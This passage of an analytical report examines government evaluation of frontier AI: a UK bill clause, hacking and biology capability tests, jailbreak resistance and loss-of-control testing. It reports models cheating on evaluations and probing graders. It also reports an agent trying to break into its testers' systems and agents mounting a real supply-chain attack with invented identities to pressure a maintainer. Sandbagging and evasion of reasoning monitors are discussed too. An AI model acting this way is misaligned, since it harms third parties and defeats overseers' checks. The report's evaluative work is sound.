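In October, Narayan promised to explore changes to the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, complained that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers, IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment that would help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. After consultation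 with industry, ministers would set out the detail in secondary legislation, which they write under powers in an act.

Accounts of the clause differ widely. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. She argues that the bill could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used the model.

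In *Cyber security*, Miller describes the clause as much narrower, saying it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, whose firm HelmGuard works on AI security, thinks this is too little. One of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from the firm's live systems, but the firm's defences stopped it. There was no incident, so under the bill the firm could choose whether to report the attempt. He also objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had", since many companies do not monitor their agents at all.

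The two readings are partly compatible. A power to investigate incidents could let officials question a foreign developer and demand its test results. How far they could go would depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write. The government has not clarified what the clause would cover. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

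Neither Miller's nor Smith's reading of the clause would have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. On Miller's reading, the clause applies only after an incident. On Smith's, it applies only once a British energy company or data centre uses the model or something built on it, and Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. The clause may still make developers more forthcoming, because a company that expects an investigation after an accident has a reason to let testers examine its model beforehand.

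The House of Lords added the provision on AI agents, and MPs debated it in November. At the end of that month the government still planned to pass the bill, IBTimes UK reported, so none of these powers was yet in force.

Ministers have since argued against going further. In early December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, suggested that developers must allow independent testing. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds was asked whether the law could require this and replied that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. He said that having "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having no regulation.

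Some evidence supports Reynolds. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union, where the rules on AI are stricter. A British testing law might raise the UK figure towards the EU's. But the events of September showed that Britain can lose access without passing any law. Reynolds's argument is also weaker for a company that would have to give up large existing earnings in Britain to avoid a test, and strongest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer was not offering to British customers anyway.

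### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these arrangements time government access relative to a model's release, but a company can use a model for months before releasing it. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for its own research, and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 July. Under Order 14409, the government might get access on 1 June, after nearly five months of internal use. If the company never planned to release the model, there would be no release date from which to calculate when access should begin.

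That matters more as developers hand more of their own work to AI. AISI's directors told Burnham in their November letter that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that the trend appeared to be accelerating, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A developer may gain more from keeping a model that is very good at AI research in-house than from selling it, and keeping it in-house also makes it harder for competitors to study. The systems most relevant to recursive self-improvement could therefore be the last to reach government testers.

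A model can also do damage outside the company before its release. Agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and gained access to its production database. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed.

Governments see some models before release. CAISI has tested unreleased models, Anthropic has shared systems during development, and Order 14409 allows developers to share models they are still building. In each case the company chooses which model to show and when, and officials cannot ask for a model they don't know exists.

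A government could close part of the gap by asking for access when a company first lets a model work on the company's code or research with little supervision, which is closer to when the danger begins than release is. The reporting duty in Order 14110 also did not depend on whether the company meant to release the model. Officials would have to rely on the company to tell them when a model had started such work, unless they could see what was running in its data centres.

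## Testing for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry

Testers have to measure how much harm a model could help someone do, without causing any themselves. For hacking, they let the model attack computer networks that exist only for the test. For biology and chemistry, they mostly ask the model for knowledge and advice, then mark its answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of these results. The institute has since published many more on hacking but few on biology and chemistry.

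### From a task to a score

Testers start by writing a task that stands in for part of a real attack. The simplest kind in hacking is a "capture the flag" puzzle, in which testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a flawed system. The model passes if it finds the text, so marking needs no judgement. AISI's full set contains 96 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a beginner with some technical background to tasks that require ten years' experience.

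AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as planning experiments and laboratory technique. These questions have no flag to find, so AISI uses software to mark the answers, and for some questions that software is itself an AI model. A marker that favoured long or confident answers would inflate scores, and AISI is still working on ways to check its markers.

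Testers then need a human score for comparison. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on the biology questions and 48 per cent on the chemistry ones, so a model that scored 50 per cent would outscore them on both. AISI measures the difficulty of a hacking task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It has timed experts on over a third of these tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

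A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability. They give it software tools, write instructions and limit how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, it can use. AISI spent two weeks improving this set-up for a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the new set-up, the model also reached a 25 per cent success rate using only about 13 per cent as many tokens as with a basic one. The model had not changed, so testers who skipped this work would have underestimated its ability.

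AISI usually runs each task ten times and scores it by the fraction of runs passed, so three passes give a score of 0.3. It then averages the task scores. It calculates the standard error of that average by dividing the scores' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, by the square root of the number of tasks.

AISI uses a 70-task set to compare models across the years, but only eight of those tasks are at expert level. Expert-level scores matter most for judging danger, yet they are the least certain because they are based on so few tasks. Suppose the standard deviation of scores across tasks is 0.4. With 70 tasks, the standard error is 0.048, and the model's true average probably lies within about 9 percentage points of the measured one. With eight tasks, the standard error is 0.14, and the margin grows to about 28 points.

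The formula also treats every task as a separate piece of evidence. If three puzzles depend on the same trick, a tester learns little more from all three than from one. In its guidance on evaluation statistics (AI 800-3), NIST argues that results are more valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing them. Doing so would make assumptions like this one explicit.

### Hacking puzzles and simulated networks

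In its Trends Report, AISI recorded the first model to solve any of its expert-level tasks. No model had completed one before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well as Mythos Preview. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 per cent of the hardest tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6 per cent, though AISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was higher. The gap between the two models is too small to show which is better at hacking. GPT-5.5 also solved a puzzle in less than 11 minutes that might take a human expert 12 hours.

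Each puzzle tests one skill, but an intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, and no retries, would complete all 32 about 3 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent, it would succeed about half the time. Models can retry in practice, but the large effect of small gains in reliability per step helps to explain why complete attacks went from unknown to common within months.

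Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. The test range had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

| Model | AISI published | Range | Successful attempts |
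|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
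| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The two Mythos versions show how soon a result can go out of date. The rise from three successes to six could be luck, since each version had only ten attempts. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems and that no model had solved before. Anthropic had only given AISI a newer version of the same model, and had not released a new one in between.

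Zero Energy is much harder. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. In the earlier ranges the builders had planted a route for the attacker to find, but in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) the models had to find their own. Their goal was to gain administrator control of the fictional company's research systems, and they started without login details. They formed theories about how the defences worked, ran experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 worth of tokens.

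AISI listed several reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran software that responds to suspicious activity automatically, but no security staff were watching. A Windows feature that protects login details was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that the researchers described this as a position of "assumed compromise".

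The router mistake weakens any claim that the models could have broken in from outside. It probably doesn't explain the difference between generations, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would do that well less than one time in twenty.

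A separate evaluation suggests that Zero Energy might have shown a smaller improvement if it had included security staff. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involve evading detection, it scored 52 per cent, against 51 per cent for the older model. Zero Energy showed a large improvement partly because it required little evasion, the skill that had hardly improved.

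### Time horizons

A time horizon puts a model's results from many tasks on a single scale. It is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need rather than how long the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on the institute's short hacking tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate.

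AISI then fits a curve to the best models over time to estimate how quickly the horizon doubles. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for models since late 2024.

That change makes a large difference over two years. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every eight months, it doubles three times in 24 months and reaches 8 hours (2^3), or one working day of expert effort. If it doubles every five months, it doubles 4.8 times and reaches about 28 hours (2^4.8), or three and a half working days.

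The faster rate does not depend on one unusual model, since the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model AISI left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, implied 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, though in May the institute could not tell whether they reflected a faster trend or a one-off jump.

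By then AISI's tasks were too easy to measure the newest models' horizons. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI can calculate a horizon only if a model starts to fail as tasks get longer, so it keeps the low token limit to make newer models fail more often and to allow comparison with older ones. Without the limit, it could not calculate a horizon for the newer models. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

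### Biology and chemistry

On AISI's biology questions, the best models overtook the human experts in early 2024 and by late 2025 scored up to 60 per cent higher in relative terms. The experts scored 38 per cent and the best model about 61 per cent, so it still missed more than a third of the marks.

Someone who knows the theory can still fail in the laboratory for practical reasons. AISI therefore asks models what might have gone wrong with an experiment and how to fix it. On the biology version, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models scored about 84 per cent. Another version adds pictures a beginner might send, such as one of a contaminated dish. Models did far worse than experts on this version until mid-2025, when they overtook them.

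Models were weaker at longer design tasks. They could find the DNA sequences for a design in online databases, but struggled to put them together in the right order.

All these tests measure the model by itself. AISI also tested uplift, the help a model gives people, by asking non-experts to write instructions for a virology laboratory procedure. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The group with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, at the 95 per cent level if AISI followed the usual convention.

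Odds are successes divided by failures, so the practical effect depends on how many people succeed without help. If 10 in 100 do, the odds are 10 to 90, and multiplying them by 4.7 gives about 34 successes in 100. If 50 in 100 do, the result is about 82. Even at the lower end of the interval, 10 successes in 100 would rise to about 24.

Workable written instructions do not guarantee that someone can complete the experiment. AISI scored instructions out of 10, counted anything below 5 as unworkable, and checked a selection in a real laboratory. In other studies, it found that novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The link between consulting the model and success is weaker evidence that the model helped, because persistent people might ask more questions and also do better without any help.

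A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and time to practise. AISI sensibly withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, but this means outsiders can't judge how closely those tasks resemble making a weapon.

AISI's biology posts of October 2026 covered ways to limit access to dangerous abilities. In one study, AISI tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, a developer that publishes a paper about a tool gets less protection than it expects from restricting access to the tool. In the other, AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous data before training. Removing the data worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but someone might be able to undo the effect by training the model further.

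### How long safeguards hold

AISI tests safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested, so how much time experts needed to find each jailbreak was a more useful measure than whether they could find one.

Testers took 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse. For another system, released six months later, they took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Biological misuse is among the areas companies defend best. Safeguards against other kinds of request were often much easier to get past, and some recent systems failed against simple, widely known methods.

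The 40-fold difference is real progress, but it depends partly on what attackers already knew. The testers broke the first system with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a method for the second. If someone publishes that method and the company does not fix the weakness, the next attacker may need only minutes. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems. As such techniques improve, the cost of computing may become a better measure of how well a system is defended than hours of expert work.

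More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting attacks. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the effort a company put into its defences mattered more.

Jailbreaking a model also does not prove that it is dangerous, because the model may comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice cannot use. Officials need the capability tests as well to estimate the danger from a jailbreak.

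### Chinese and open-weight models

Safeguards matter much less for open-weight models, because users can remove them cheaply. The main question is how soon open-weight models will acquire abilities that only closed models have now. CAISI has concentrated on Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, since the AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate them.

In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's best model scored 40 per cent on the hacking benchmark Cybench, against 74 per cent for GPT-5, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent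 of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Lutnick announced that the results showed American AI "dominates", but CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that CAISI called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its methods and said it was not asserting that any model was superior. TechRepublic added that the testers ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the results would leave out any filters the company adds. The evaluation is still a good test of the risk, though a poor one of DeepSeek's service, because a criminal could run the weights in the same way.

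CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, used a more elaborate method taken from the design of school exams, where examiners estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty.

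CAISI converted the results to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. V4 Pro was never more than six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's five science and mathematics benchmarks. But it scored 32 per cent on hacking, compared with 71 for GPT-5.5, and 44 per cent on a private programming test, compared with 78. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

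The eight-month figure gives five fields equal weight, so it averages near-equality in mathematics with a large gap in hacking. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. The science questions were general, so they do not show whether V4 Pro could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although CAISI's remit covers both risks.

AISI looked only at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 each with closed models released earlier. GLM-5.2 was the best at hacking of the open-weight models AISI had tested by then.

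| Evaluator and model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 |
| DeepSeek, on V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | About 2 |

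V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model seven months older, so it lagged further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, where the gap was five months. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' joint test of whether the model could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it scored 32 per cent overall, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

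Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, in February. The three-month lag is more relevant to a defender who worries about any success at all, while the five-month lag better describes the model's typical attempt.

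A lower price can make up for some of a weaker model's lack of ability. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about three in four. Extra attempts would help much less if the model always got stuck at the same step.

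Developers can also widen the gap on purpose. In October, Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions. It still beat Kimi K3, so the restrictions only slowed the rise in hacking ability.

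In December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh assumed a lag of four to six months for open-weight models and expected some to reach hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### When scores mislead

Tests can become obsolete faster than governments can build them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At the rate AISI estimated in February, models' time horizon would have roughly doubled during those five months. Once every strong model passes a test, the test can't show which model is the most dangerous or whether the next one is worse. The US Department of Energy's testing tool Stormbreaker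 makes a scenario harder until the model fails. That should keep a test useful for longer, although somebody still has to invent the harder versions.

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which AISI calls "sandbagging". Models can sandbag when told to, but AISI's Trends Report describes a search of more than 2,700 records of past tests that found no model reasoning openly about doing so unprompted. In a few cases, models noticed the test and behaved differently. The search could only catch models that wrote down their intention, and AISI expects detection to become harder as models do more reasoning without writing it out.

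Models can also learn a lot about the test they are in. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide who was running the test. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Models have also cheated in all of AISI's hacking evaluations, which can make their scores too high.

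Even an accurate score does not show how much harm a model would do. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and reported a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is good evidence that a high score does not lead straight to disaster, but weaker evidence that the ability was harmless, because GPT-5.5's public version had safeguards and many targets have defenders. If an open-weight model had the same ability, only the defenders would limit the harm.

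Developers face a similar difficulty when they set limits for themselves. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given a general goal. GPT-6 Astra did something close to that in Zero Energy, which AISI describes as a hardened network. Irregular found that the same model could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. Whether the model reaches the "Critical" level depends on how many defences a target needs to count as hardened.

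Whether AI could compromise British networks may depend more on how well they are defended than on the model. Haigh warned that Zero Energy does not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. AISI did not measure how much more a human attacker could do with the models' help. It plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, which would show whether the models can also break in.

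## Testing for loss of control

Hacking tests begin with an instruction to break in. To assess loss of control, a government also has to find out how often a model does something harmful or forbidden without being asked. Testers call this the model's propensity.

### Why propensity needs its own tests

A single success proves that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a network, so testers give it tools, instructions and computing time to help it succeed. The same help would ruin a test of propensity, because a model that attacks when told to is only following instructions. To test propensity, testers have to give the model an ordinary task, leave a forbidden route open, and count how often the model takes that route over many runs.

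How often a model breaks rules depends heavily on the situation. It may do so more often when a task is very hard or looks like an exercise. A rate measured on hacking puzzles may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it drafts letters in a benefits office.

AISI has built tests of both ability and propensity. To measure ability, it published RepliBench in 2025, which tests whether models can copy themselves to other machines, and a benchmark in March 2026 of whether agents can break out of their sealed environments. In April 2026 it published work on propensity, covering whether models would sabotage AI safety research and when and why they act against a user's intentions.

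Officials need to know both how often a model attempts something harmful and how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent has the opportunity for a harmful shortcut in one task out of 100, attempts it one time in ten, and succeeds in one attempt out of five. It then causes harm in one task out of 5,000. If the next model attempts the shortcut just as often but succeeds in four attempts out of five, it causes harm in one task out of 1,250. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also says that the consequences of rule-breaking could grow as models improve, even if they break rules no more often.

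### What officials mean by loss of control

A propensity test needs a definition of the behaviour it measures, and British ministers have been slow to define loss of control. In February 2026 an MP asked how DSIT defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan replied in March that models might behave in "unintended or unforeseen ways" and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously. He described AISI's research on ability and propensity, but did not define the term or mention other departments.

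He had been similarly general in December 2025, when he told Parliament that the risk "warrants close attention", according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate the next month. The government had commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies, and in July 2025 RAND had already recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear, shared definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting such an event.

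The Lords Library took its account of loss of control from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned. Loss of control is passive when people stop overseeing a system properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or too complex to follow, or because competition pushes a company to automate more than it can check. It is active when the system itself undermines human control. A system might do this because someone designed it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intend.

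Testers can look for active loss of control by watching a model. Passive loss of control depends on how many decisions an organisation hands over to AI and whether its staff still check them, so detecting it would require someone to examine the organisation rather than just the model.

Official views of the likelihood of loss of control have shifted since 2023. City AM's *No10* reported that government scientists, writing before the Bletchley summit, could not rule out an existential threat from future AI but thought it "highly unlikely", partly because the AI would have to avoid being switched off. The Lords Library found in late 2025 that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control but disagreed about whether or when it would. In a Lords debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted AISI's description of the worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

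### Five models, 475 runs each

In July 2026 AISI published how often five models broke the rules on its hacking tasks. Each task limited how the model could find the flag. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal by going outside those limits or doing something the rules prohibited. All five models cheated in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to.

AISI ran each model 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

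| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 8.5–14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 6.5–11.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 5.4–10.2% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. The standard error of a proportion p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 1.6 percentage points, so two standard errors give a margin of about 3 points either way. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is therefore probably real. The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that the company's models behaved better or worse from one version to the next.

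As with AISI's ability scores, those margins are too narrow if the results are not independent, and a task with a tempting loophole would have the same loophole on every attempt. Suppose the 475 runs were five attempts at each of 95 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task. The margins would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, and the margin on GPT-5.4's rate would be more than 5 points.

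Finding no cheating would also have left the model's true rate uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance that the model never cheats in 475 runs is (1 − p)^475, which falls to 5 per cent only when p reaches about 0.6 per cent. A model with no recorded cases could therefore still cheat about once in 160 runs. If companies gave such an agent 10,000 similar tasks a day, it would cheat on about 60 of them. By the same 5 per cent standard, testers would need about 30,000 runs without cheating to lower the upper limit on the rate to one in 10,000.

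Models tried to cheat by searching the internet for answers, attacking systems that were not the target, or probing the marking software for the solution. AISI used another AI model to search the records of the runs for cheating, and checked its accuracy against examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting rates as a lower bound because the searching model may have missed some attempts.

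AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods made a large difference. That is fairly encouraging, since developers can change how they train models. But researchers had reported such cheating in frontier models more than a year earlier, and developers had still not trained it out.

It would be much easier to ask a model whether it had broken the rules, but the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

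The written reasoning that models produce as they work was not much better evidence. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of the cases, because the model itself determines how much to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action.

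In a more serious case, a mistake in the set-up had made a task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thought it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

### The incident on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a more serious case that followed within days. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times in a hacking exercise. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

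In the worst sequence, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which would have spread it to everyone who used the project. The agent invented identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. A person spotted the code and refused it. Investigators found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

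AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which means the agents had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement.

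Because of the set-up, some agents also wrongly believed that they could not finish the task without going beyond its limits. This probably contributed to their behaviour, since models seem more likely to take forbidden routes when a task is very hard. It does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The tests do not give a reliable rate of unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But the nine runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The other five models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs between them, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

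AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. If it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary use, though the risk to the maintainer was the same.

It is also unclear whether the incident counts as loss of control. The Cabinet Office's description requires a system to act outside human direction, and the agents did. But AISI stopped them within about an hour of noticing, so the incident would not count under a definition that requires people to be unable to stop the system. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days. AISI had no live monitoring of the test, so general security monitoring detected the activity instead.

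The institute ended every run of the exercise, stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then planned several changes:

- staff must justify giving a model internet access, which had been the default on its simulated networks, and finer controls limit what the model can reach
- monitoring software watches each test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope
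- staff check that each task is solvable by the intended route.

AISI also began to audit its past tests for similar behaviour. It intended to have METR review the incident independently, though the two were still working out the review's scope. Before all of this work was finished, AISI evaluated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, ahead of its release in early September. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

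### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

A simulation lets testers look for the same behaviour without putting a real maintainer at risk. On 28 September AISI reported that, in a new evaluation, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Gooding noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests had also found the model exceeding the scope of its tasks.

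OpenAI had reached a more favourable view, because its own tests suggested that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true. For example, if the older model broke a rule in ten runs out of 100, one of them seriously, and the newer model did so in six, three of them seriously, the newer model would break rules less often but be more dangerous. Officials therefore need rates for each kind of violation, sorted by severity.

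OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade the software that monitors their reasoning, mostly when testers instructed them to. It saw no sign that the models were hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, but this ability could make low rates of rule-breaking harder to trust. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

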